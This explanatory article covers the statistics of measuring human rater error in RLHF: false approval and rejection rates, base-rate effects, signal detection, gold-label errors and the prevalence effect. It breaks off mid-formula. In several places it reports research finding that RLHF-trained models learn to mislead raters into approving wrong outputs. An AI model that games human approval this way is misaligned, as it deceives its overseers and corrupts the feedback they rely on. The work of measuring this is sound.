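# Statistical pitfalls in estimating human rater error rates during model training

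## What is a rater error rate, and what is the gap between approval and correctness?

Developers of large language models rely on raters, people who read a model's outputs, such as answers to questions or short computer programs, and decide whether each is correct or acceptable. Raters approve some outputs that are wrong and reject some that are right, and a rater error rate is the frequency of these mistakes. Researchers estimate it by comparing the raters' verdicts with gold labels, the best available verdicts on the same outputs. The approval–correctness gap is the share of outputs that raters approve minus the share that are correct. Both figures matter most for models that learn from human approval, since such a model can learn to win approval without being right. Both also depend on factors other than the raters' skill, including how many of the outputs are wrong and how long the raters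 have to look at them.

### How human verdicts enter training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of the model's outputs and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model whose scores are meant to predict what raters would like. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its outputs score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

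The fitting step usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one in 70% of comparisons. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer about 0.85 above the right one (the natural logarithm of 70/30), and training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. This happens because a mistake that most raters share is indistinguishable from a preference in the comparison data. Random slips do less harm because they shrink the difference between the scores without changing their order.

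Researchers measure rater error at successive checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, because training selects for high scores. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model instead of improving. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of raters before and after training, extends this worry to people. Since the reward model imitates human judgments, wrong outputs that score well with it may fool raters too. If so, we would expect approval to rise between checkpoints while correctness stays flat, or raters to approve a larger share of the wrong outputs.

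These studies differ from training in two ways. First, raters in training mostly compare two outputs, while raters in the studies mostly judge one. Second, the tasks tend to differ, because gold labels are easiest to get where a computer, or careful people without a time limit, can determine what is correct. On many such tasks, developers can skip the raters and train on the check itself, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Researchers therefore tend to measure rater error on the tasks where training needs raters least, and have to argue that the result also holds for tasks without a check.

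### Four outcomes and the rates they yield

A rater can approve or reject an output, and the gold label can be correct or incorrect, which gives four possible outcomes. For example, a rater might review 100 outputs, 40 of them correct, and approve 36 of the correct ones and 18 of the incorrect ones.

| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approves | 36 | 18 (false approvals) | 54 |
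| Rater rejects | 4 (false rejections) | 42 | 46 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false approval rate (FAR) is the share of incorrect outputs that the rater approves, here 18 of 60, or 30%. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of correct outputs that the rater rejects, here 4 of 40, or 10%. The overall error rate is the share of verdicts that disagree with the gold label, here 22%. The base rate is the share of outputs that are incorrect, here 60%.

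The error rate depends on what the 18 false approvals are divided by. They are 30% of the incorrect outputs, 18% of all outputs and a third of the approved outputs. Someone who plans to train a model on approved outputs may care most about the last figure, but it is not the FAR, and it changes with the base rate even if the rater's habits stay the same.

Papers use "positive" in opposite senses, so the same name can refer to different rates. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong output that a rater takes for correct, so their false positive rate is a FAR. *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing document retrieval, checks an automatic filter against human judgement with "Fail" as the positive class, so a bad item that gets past the filter is a false negative. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, likewise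 count what people are looking for (cancerous cells) as the positive and a miss as a false negative. Comparing the false positive rates of Wen and colleagues and of *RARE* would therefore mean comparing a FAR with an FRR.

*RARE* also shows how much the choice of divisor affects an error rate. Its filter let through 20 of the 150 items that human judges had found bad. The paper reports this as 4.2% false negatives, dividing by all 480 items in the check. Dividing by the 150 bad items gives a FAR of 13%.

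All of these rates treat the gold label as correct, but gold labels can be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an audit of cybersecurity question sets that selected questions on which at least half of the tested models chose the same answer against the gold label. An automated verifier classified the gold label as wrong in 23.8% of the selected questions it checked and correct in 65.4%. Because the audit selected suspicious cases, the 23.8% figure doesn't estimate how often labels are wrong across the full question sets, but these are the cases in which a careful rater would disagree with a wrong label.

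A gold label can also be accurate but cover less than the rater was asked to judge. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), an experiment on AI judges, the label recorded only whether an answer had adopted one particular false claim, while the judges had to flag any factual error. People reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged but the label had not. None of the flags was a genuine false alarm, and in 22 cases the judge had caught another real error. A human rater in that position would have correct flags counted as false rejections.

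A few wrong labels can noticeably change the measured FAR. Suppose that 5 of the 60 outputs marked incorrect in the table above are in fact correct, and that the rater's true FAR is 30% and the rater rejects 10% of correct outputs. The rater then approves about 16.5 of the 55 truly wrong outputs and 4.5 of the 5 mislabelled ones. That is 21 of 60, so the measured FAR is 35%.

### From the two error rates to the gap

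Write c for the share of outputs that are correct, so that the base rate is 1 − c. The approved outputs consist of the correct ones that the rater did not reject, c × (1 − FRR), and the incorrect ones that the rater let through, (1 − c) × FAR. Subtracting c leaves

gap = (1 − c) × FAR − c × FRR

In words, the gap is false approvals minus false rejections, each as a share of all outputs. The overall error rate is the sum of the same two terms. For a rater with a FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10%, this gives:

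| Share correct (c) | False approvals, % of all outputs | False rejections, % of all outputs | Gap, points | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18 | 4 | +14 | 22% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | −6 | 12% |

The rater's error rates are the same in every row. When most outputs are wrong, the rater has many chances to approve a wrong one, so approval overstates correctness. When nearly all are right, false rejections outnumber false approvals, so approval understates correctness. The two are equal when c is FAR / (FAR + FRR), which is 75% here. The algebra is the same for AI judges, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrating it with the same two rates.

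The gap can therefore be zero even when raters make many mistakes. In the middle row, 15% of the verdicts are wrong, but the wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. A rater who never reads the outputs and approves 75% of them at random has a FAR of 75% and an FRR of 25%. If 75% of the outputs are correct, this rater's gap is also zero, although 37.5% of the verdicts are wrong. The gap can also change from one checkpoint to the next while the raters stay the same, because it depends on c.

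The relation also runs backwards. If the two error rates are available from some outputs with gold labels, the share of correct outputs in a set without them is

c = (share approved − FAR) / (1 − FAR − FRR)

With 54% approved, this is (54 − 30) / (100 − 30 − 10), or 40%, which matches the figure in the first table. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 on estimating prevalence from imperfect measurements. The correction fails for the person who approves at random, because their approvals carry no information about correctness. Their FAR and FRR add up to 100%, so the divisor is zero. The correction also assumes that the error rates from the labelled outputs hold for the unlabelled ones, which is a strong assumption when the two sets come from different checkpoints.

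### Sensitivity and criterion

A rater's FAR can rise because the rater has become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because the rater has become more willing to approve. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two causes.

The theory assumes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but the distributions for wrong and correct outputs overlap. The rater rejects an output when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the averages. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer can shift the criterion to suit the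 payoffs. A rater who loses money for every wrong output they approve has reason to reject on weaker evidence, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

Both quantities follow from the two error rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the rater rejects, 1 − FAR, and the false-alarm rate is the FRR. With z the function that turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, the usual formulas, given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) among other places, are

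d′ = z(H) − z(FRR)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(FRR)]

A positive criterion means that the rater wants strong evidence before rejecting, and so leans towards approval. The rater from the earlier tables has H = 70% and FRR = 10%, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a criterion of +0.38. Now let the FAR rise from 30% to 45%, once through a shift of criterion alone and once through a loss of sensitivity alone:

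| | FAR | FRR | d′ | Criterion | Gap at c = 40% | Overall error rate at c = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater | 30% | 10% | 1.81 | +0.38 | +14 points | 22% |
| More lenient | 45% | 5% | 1.81 | +0.78 | +25 points | 29% |
| Less discerning | 45% | 19% | 1.01 | +0.38 | +19 points | 35% |

A study that reported only the FAR could not distinguish the lenient rater from the less discerning one. The gap is misleading here because it is smaller for the less discerning rater, who makes more mistakes but whose extra false rejections offset some of the false approvals. The overall error rate can also miss a change in leniency. At c = 75%, the move to leniency would leave it unchanged at about 15%, even though the rater would approve 50% more wrong outputs.

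The distinction between skill and criterion matters because the rarity of wrong outputs, haste and tiredness can each affect either one. A rater who rarely sees a wrong output may stop expecting one and demand more evidence before marking an output wrong. A rater who is short of time may miss the evidence, or may see it and approve anyway because there is no time to make sure. The remedies also differ, since changing payoffs or instructions can move a rater's criterion but can't give them skill they lack. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* reports the two measures separately for a similar reason, since each can affect accuracy independently of the other.

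The formulas assume that the two distributions are normal and have equal variance. One FAR and one FRR are not enough to check this assumption. If it is false, an apparent change in sensitivity may be partly a change in criterion. In medical statistics, "sensitivity" instead means the share of positive cases that a test catches, which is a hit rate and changes with the criterion.

### The target quantity

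So far we have treated a FAR of 30% as a fixed property of a rater. Medical textbooks often treat a diagnostic test's error rates the same way. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them inherently stable "for all intents and purposes", while granting that study design and population can shift them in practice. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* objects that the usual definition doesn't specify which population the sick people belong to, which matters because diseases vary in severity and tests catch severe cases more easily. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models this effect for a test that moves from a hospital clinic to a general practice, where the disease is rarer. If the threshold for a positive result stays the same, the test catches a smaller share of the people who have the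 disease and clears a larger share of those who don't.

The objection applies at least as strongly to raters, because some errors in outputs are much easier to see than others. A rater might miss 10% of blatant errors and 60% of subtle ones. If 40% of the wrong outputs contain subtle errors, the FAR is 30%. If 80% do, it is 50%, even though the rater's habits haven't changed. Even d′ would fall, since it depends on both the rater and the set of outputs.

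A bare percentage leaves out what statisticians call the estimand, the exact quantity a study means to estimate. For rater error, the estimand is the error rate of specified raters on specified outputs under specified conditions. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), a paper on quantitative social science, argues that every study should state its estimand in precise terms that do not depend on any statistical model. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives an example of how the raters in a sample can differ from the ones who matter. Workers on an online marketplace tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, while the users of a healthcare chatbot may be mostly older women. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers state their conclusions for a defined context under stated conditions.

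A target quantity must specify which programs are rated, who rates them, and under what conditions. "The false approval rate of human raters" is too vague, but "the share of incorrect programs from the final checkpoint, on problems drawn at random from a named collection, that computer science students approve when they have ten minutes and can run the code" is specific enough. Even a specific quantity may be the wrong one for the purpose. Measuring how much error entered the reward model requires the rate for the people who supplied the training comparisons, working at the speed they did, and paid students with ten minutes per program may be a poor stand-in for them.

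## How can the gap change when the raters have not?

Training is meant to change how often a model is right, so the share of correct outputs, c, usually differs between two checkpoints. This difference can change the gap and the overall error rate even if the raters' FAR and FRR stay the same.

When a correct output replaces a wrong one, raters have one fewer chance to approve falsely and one more chance to reject falsely. Both changes lower the gap. Each 10-point rise in c lowers it by a tenth of FAR + FRR, which is 4 points for raters with a FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10%. The overall error rate for the same raters falls by only 2 points, because the increase in false rejections partly offsets the decrease in false approvals. If the raters were worse at judging correct outputs than wrong ones, their overall error rate would rise as the model improved.

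With these raters, approval rises by only 6 points for every 10-point rise in correctness, so a rise in correctness alone narrows the gap. This gives a rough check on any comparison of checkpoints. If correctness rose and the gap widened, the change in correctness can't be the reason. If correctness rose and the gap narrowed, the raters may still have become worse, because the rise in correctness can hide their decline.

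The share of wrong outputs can shift a lot between models. On ChatGPT traffic with web browsing enabled, OpenAI found at least one major incorrect claim in 22.0% of responses from o3 and 4.8% of those from the newer gpt-5-thinking. These are separate models, not checkpoints of one training run, but the arithmetic is the same. If raters with a FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10% had judged both sets of responses, approval would have been about 1 point lower than correctness for o3 and about 8 points lower for gpt-5-thinking. Approval would have risen by 10 points while correctness rose by 17.

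The base rate can also go up. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automatic fact-checking, cites a leaderboard of hallucination rates, or how often models make things up. In October 2026, the rate was 12.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the raters above, that difference alone would raise the gap by 2 points, and readers of a study that reported only the gap might conclude that the newer model was better at winning undeserved approval.

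### Accuracy when wrong outputs are rare

Many studies summarise raters by their accuracy, which is 100% minus the overall error rate. Accuracy is a poor guide to skill when nearly all the outputs are correct. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a rater who approves everything without reading it has an accuracy of 95%. The rater with a FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10%, who reads the outputs and catches most of the errors, has an accuracy of 89%.

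| | FAR | FRR | Accuracy, half of outputs wrong | Accuracy, 5% of outputs wrong | Gap, 5% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 95% | +5 points |
| Reads the outputs | 30% | 10% | 80% | 89% | −8 points |

The careless rater's gap is also closer to zero. For this pair, the careless rater is more accurate when the base rate is below 12.5%, because the careful rater then rejects more correct outputs than wrong ones. At those base rates, a study that paid for accuracy would give raters a financial incentive not to read the outputs.

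Youden's index avoids this problem because it does not depend on the base rate. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) defines it as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which for raters equals 100% − FAR − FRR. The rater who approves everything has an index of zero at any base rate, and the one who reads has an index of 60%.

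On some tasks that people check, strong models now fail less often than in this example. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested models on extracting calcium-binding measurements from research papers, a task whose results a researcher would otherwise have to check by hand. With a detailed prompt written by experts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 99.5% accuracy. A researcher who approved every output without reading it would therefore be right 99.5% of the time.

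The base rate still varied widely within that task. Across the models tested, they identified the two numerical quantities correctly in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but the protein preparation in only 80.7%. A rater with fixed habits would show a different gap and accuracy for each field.

The gap can depend as much on which outputs are rated as on the model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 medical claims that an automatic verifier had accepted, and found 5 wrong. Some of the claims came from a group that a second AI judge had disputed, so the paper reweighted the result to estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The error rate was 27.3% among the disputed claims and 2.2% among those drawn at random. Raters with a FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10% would have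 a gap of about +1 point on the disputed claims and −9 points on the random ones.

### Separating the error rates from the mix of outputs

In practice, c and the raters' error rates often change together. Consider two checkpoints:

| | Share correct (c) | FAR | FRR | Share approved | Gap | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 50% | 30% | 10% | 60% | +10 points | 20% |
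| Checkpoint B | 70% | 40% | 10% | 75% | +5 points | 19% |

The raters approve 40% of the wrong outputs at checkpoint B, up from 30%. The gap still halves, the overall error rate barely changes, and the share of approved outputs that are wrong falls from 25% to 16%. The rise in the FAR doesn't show up in these three measures because checkpoint B produces fewer wrong outputs for the raters to miss.

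Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates. A town with many old residents can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if people of any given age are equally likely to die in both. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed a way to divide such a difference into a part due to the death rates at each age and a part due to the age structure. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of these methods, gives her formula, which in words is

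difference = sum of (change in a group's rate × the group's average share) + sum of (change in a group's share × the group's average rate)

Each average is taken over the two populations, so neither serves as the standard for the other.

This applies to raters if every false approval scores +1, every false rejection −1 and every right verdict 0. The gap is then the average score over all outputs. The average score is the FAR among incorrect outputs and minus the FRR among correct ones. Correct and incorrect outputs correspond to the age groups, and their average scores correspond to the death rates.

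| Group | Share, A → B | Average score, A → B | Part from error rates | Part from mix of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect outputs | 50% → 30% | +30 → +40 | +10 × 40% = +4 | −20% × 35 = −7 |
| Correct outputs | 50% → 70% | −10 → −10 | 0 × 60% = 0 | +20% × −10 = −2 |
| Total | | | +4 points | −9 points |

The gap fell by 5 points. The raters' higher FAR added 4 points, and the better mix of outputs subtracted 9. The 4 points are how much the gap would have grown, from 6 points to 10, if both checkpoints had been right 60% of the time, which is the average of their actual figures. The same method splits the 1-point fall in the overall error rate into +4 points from the raters and −5 from the mix.

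The size of each part depends on the weights. Suppose we instead weight the change in error rates by checkpoint B's mix and the change in mix by checkpoint A's error rates, following the form of the decomposition in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025). The parts are then +3 and −8. If the checkpoints swap roles, the parts are +5 and −10. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes this dependence on the reference group as a known property of two-part decompositions.

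The disagreement comes from the interaction between the two changes. The FAR rose by 10 points while the share of incorrect outputs fell by 20 points, and the product of these changes, −2 points, can't be attributed to either one alone. Some researchers report the interaction as a third part. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does so in its main analysis and also gives Kitagawa's symmetric version, which assigns half of the interaction to each side. All of these choices are valid, and here they give the same signs. When they give different signs, the data don't support a simple statement about whether the raters' errors widened the gap.

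The part from the error rates can be close to zero even when those rates have changed, because false approvals and false rejections push the gap in opposite directions. Suppose the FRR had also risen at checkpoint B, from 10% to about 17%. The extra false rejections would have taken 4 points off the gap, and the part from the error rates would have been zero, although the raters had become worse at judging both kinds of output. It is therefore safer to look at the FAR and FRR terms separately than to rely on their sum.

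The decomposition also doesn't explain why the FAR rose. The +4 points count as the raters' part because they come from the raters' error rates, but those rates can rise either because the raters changed or because the remaining errors are harder to see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI monitor's score fell on one test after the model produced the behaviour in question much less often, leaving a small and unusually difficult set of cases to detect. Raters may also miss more errors simply because errors have become rare.

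The mix of outputs should matter less in the study by Wen and colleagues, who report that training made their models better at convincing raters but no better at the tasks. If c stays about the same, nearly all of a change in the gap must come from the error rates rather than the mix. Wen and colleagues also report that the FAR rose, which a change in the base rate alone can't cause if the gold labels are right.

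### Gold-label errors when wrong outputs are rare

If some gold labels are wrong, the measured FAR does depend on the base rate. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and raters approve 20% of the wrong outputs and 95% of the correct ones. The gold labels mark all 50 wrong outputs as incorrect, but they also mark 19 (2%) of the 950 correct outputs as incorrect.

The study then has 69 outputs labelled incorrect. Raters approve 10 of the 50 that are truly incorrect and about 18 of the 19 that are actually correct, or about 28 of the 69. The measured FAR is therefore about 41%, twice the true rate of 20%. More than a quarter of the "incorrect" labels are mistaken, even though the gold label is right for 98% of correct outputs.

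The effect is much smaller when wrong outputs are common. The raters and the gold label's error rate are the same in every row of this table:

| Outputs that are truly wrong, of 1,000 | Correct outputs labelled incorrect | True FAR | Measured FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 20% | 21% |
| 200 | 16 | 20% | 26% |
| 50 | 19 | 20% | 41% |
| 10 | 20 | 20% | 70% |

The rows of the table, from top to bottom, could describe a model that improves in training. The raters stay the same and the model only makes fewer mistakes, but a researcher who measured the FAR at each checkpoint would see it rise from 21% to 70% and might conclude that the model was learning to mislead its raters.

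Subtil and colleagues derive the size of this distortion for medical tests. In the terms used here, it is

measured FAR − true FAR = (100% − FAR − FRR) × share of "incorrect" labels that are mistaken

With 50 wrong outputs, this gives 75% × 19/69, or about 21 points. The distortion is larger for better raters, because they are more likely to approve the correct outputs that the gold label has marked as incorrect. The measured gap moves much less than the FAR, from −3.75 to −1.85 points in this example, because the 19 mistaken labels are a small share of the 1,000 outputs.

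The formula assumes that raters treat the mislabelled outputs like any other correct output, but they might not. For example, a correct answer written in an unusual way may be mislabelled as an error and also rejected by raters for the same reason. At the extreme, if raters rejected all 19 mislabelled outputs, the measured FAR would be 10 of 69, or 14%, which is below the true value.

Mistakes in the other direction do less harm. If the gold label marked one of the 50 wrong outputs as correct, the FAR would be calculated from the other 49 and would stay near 20%, provided the missing one was typical. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same asymmetry in content moderation at Pinterest. If 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1%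 of acceptable views, about half of all flags are false. Missed violations have a much smaller effect on the estimate. Dobi and colleagues monitor the labeller's error rates so that its mistakes don't look like a real trend.

Mistaken labels can even outnumber real errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In three sets of questions drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 cases to a faulty question, reference answer or grader, and only 4 to the model. If all 148 answers were acceptable, raters with the habits in the example above would have a measured FAR of 93% on these 152 cases. That is an upper limit, since some of the faulty questions may have had no right answer, but it suggests that a FAR can mean little when it is based on unchecked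 labels for a strong model's answers.

Few outputs are affected, so checking them takes little work. In the example, carefully rechecking the 69 outputs labelled incorrect would restore the true FAR, with no need to recheck the other 931. Rechecking only the 28 that raters approved would be less reliable, because the raters' own verdicts would then influence which labels get corrected. Medical researchers call the general practice of rechecking only the disagreements "discrepant analysis". Subtil and colleagues note that most researchers who have studied it advise against it because it tends to make the test look more accurate than it is.

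## Do raters miss more errors when errors are rare?

The previous section kept the raters' FAR and FRR fixed while the share of wrong outputs changed, but real raters' error rates may change with that share. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. If it also holds for raters, they may approve a larger share of a model's mistakes as the model improves, even if the mistakes are no harder to see.

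The target in these experiments corresponds to a wrong output, so a miss corresponds to a false approval, and a false alarm (reporting a target that isn't there) corresponds to a false rejection.

### Experiments with rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed people pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background and asked whether any was a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. They also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare. In a 2007 follow-up with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people missed 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did.

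Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave 125 new security officers five sets of bags. In the fourth set, half of the bags held a threat and the officers learned whether each answer was right. In the other four, at most 5% of the bags held a threat and the officers got no feedback. The officers detected threats better in the fourth set, and according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the improvement carried over to the last set. The design can't separate the effect of frequent threats from that of feedback because both changed at once, and practice may also have helped by the last set.

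*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how often radiologists missed the same cancers when cancers were rare and when they were common. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice than in that session. Part of the difference may be because radiologists read differently when no patient depends on the answer.

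One kind of target can also be rare even when targets in general are not. In a computer game about screening luggage, players looked for 78 illegal items. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise, but the result suggests that raters could miss an unusual kind of mistake even in a set with many wrong outputs.

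### Criterion or sensitivity?

Either a loss of sensitivity or a higher criterion could make people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with 1% to 30% targets and one with 40% to 60%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. The prevalence effect in visual search is therefore mostly a shift in criterion, and false alarms usually fall as misses rise.

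The figure of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, as we would expect if small studies with weak results often go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The direction of the shift is more certain than its size, because they expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in that direction. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

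The criterion moves the other way when targets are very common. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which 98% of the bags in a simulated luggage search held a target, and false alarms rose. Raters might similarly reject more of the correct outputs from an early checkpoint that gets almost everything wrong.

A rater who wants to be right as often as possible has a good reason to shift. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

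best criterion = ln(share correct / share wrong) / d′

For a rater with a d′ of 1.81, as in the first section's example, this gives:

| Outputs that are wrong | Best criterion | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 25% | +0.6 | 38% | 7% |
| 10% | +1.2 | 62% | 2% |
| 2% | +2.2 | 89% | 0.1% |

When only 10% of outputs are wrong, this rater is most accurate overall with a policy that approves most of the wrong ones. A stricter policy would catch more errors but add even more false rejections. Real raters may shift toward approval more or less than this, and a rater who cares more about catching errors than about accuracy should shift less.

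The criterion may not be the whole explanation. People also give up sooner when targets are rare, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention. Giving up early could matter more for raters than for people searching images. A rater who never reads a line of code has no evidence of a bug in it, so skimming would also lower the rater's sensitivity.

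### Feedback and expectations

The prevalence effect depends on whether people find out that targets are rare. In the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right, though the estimate is imprecise (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that no target was there, so people come to expect none.

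Without feedback, the effect can disappear or reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items one at a time, for example to pick out blue dots, threatening faces or unethical scientific experiments. As the category they were looking for became rarer, people who got no feedback began to put more of the ambiguous items into it. A rater who behaved this way would start to treat harmless oddities as errors once real errors became rare, so the FRR would rise and the FAR would fall.

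In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe tested 803 people who labelled pictures of skin lesions in an online app. With feedback, they missed more melanomas when 20% of the lesions were melanomas than when 50% were. Without feedback, they missed fewer at 20% than at 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found a clear reversal, with people better at recognising smooth galaxies when these were rare. They asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without giving feedback or saying what proportion were smooth. People classified 79% of the smooth galaxies correctly when 10% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and, after a long run of identical answers, wrongly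 switched to the other answer. They call this explanation tentative because it comes from exploratory analyses.

The absence of feedback doesn't guarantee a reversal, however. Epping and colleagues analyse laboratory data from students who got no feedback during the main task but were told what percentage of targets to expect. These students missed far more targets when targets were rare. People's beliefs about how common targets are may thus matter more than feedback itself, which is one of several ways to learn this. A study of raters should therefore report what the raters were told about the share of wrong outputs and whether they could have worked it out.

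### Rare cells in a labelling operation

The students in the laboratory data classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. In one experiment, 39 students worked through blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% cancerous cells, and they missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when these were rarer. In a second experiment with 57 students, one group saw mostly blocks with 10% cancerous cells and another saw mostly blocks with 90%. In the 10% blocks, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

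Developers often collect several verdicts on each item and use the majority label, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. Epping and colleagues drew seven verdicts at random for each image and took the majority. This reduced errors in most conditions, but it made misses more frequent when 10% of the cells were cancerous. Taking the majority makes the more common answer even more common, and in this condition slightly more than half of the verdicts on cancerous cells were wrong. If seven people each have an independent 51.1% chance of missing a cancerous cell, the chance that at least four of them miss it is 52.4%. False alarms likewise became more frequent when 90% of the cells were cancerous.

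Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests for prize money. Two thirds of the images in each contest stood in for unlabelled production data, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The other third were feedback items. The app showed the right answer for each of these and used them to determine the ranking. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the feedback items for some contestants and 50% for others. Some contestants answered yes or no to whether the cell was cancerous, and others used a slider to give the probability that it was.

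Contestants whose feedback items were balanced missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. This fits a shift in criterion, but two other features of the design complicate the result. Balancing the feedback items raised the share of cancerous cells in the whole contest from 20% to 30%, so these cells were also less rare overall. The contestants also saw more cancerous cells with the right answer attached, which may have taught them what to look for.

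The following table gives the results for contestants who received feedback on items of which 20% were cancerous. Epping and colleagues produced the combined labels by averaging nine people's answers.

| Answers | One person: misses | One person: false alarms | Nine people: misses | Nine people: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% | below about 3% |
| Probabilities | 35–40% | 10–15% | much lower than for yes or no | below about 3% |
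| Probabilities, each person recalibrated | 58% | about 3% | about 55% | below about 3% |
| Probabilities, each person and the average recalibrated | – | – | about 9% | about 3% |

Asking for probabilities made little difference to individual errors but improved the combined labels. A yes-or-no answer doesn't record how unsure a person is. If five people give a cell a 40% chance of being cancerous and four give it a 90% chance, the majority vote is "not cancerous", but the average probability is 62%.

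Recalibration adjusts probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. Epping and colleagues used the formula

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

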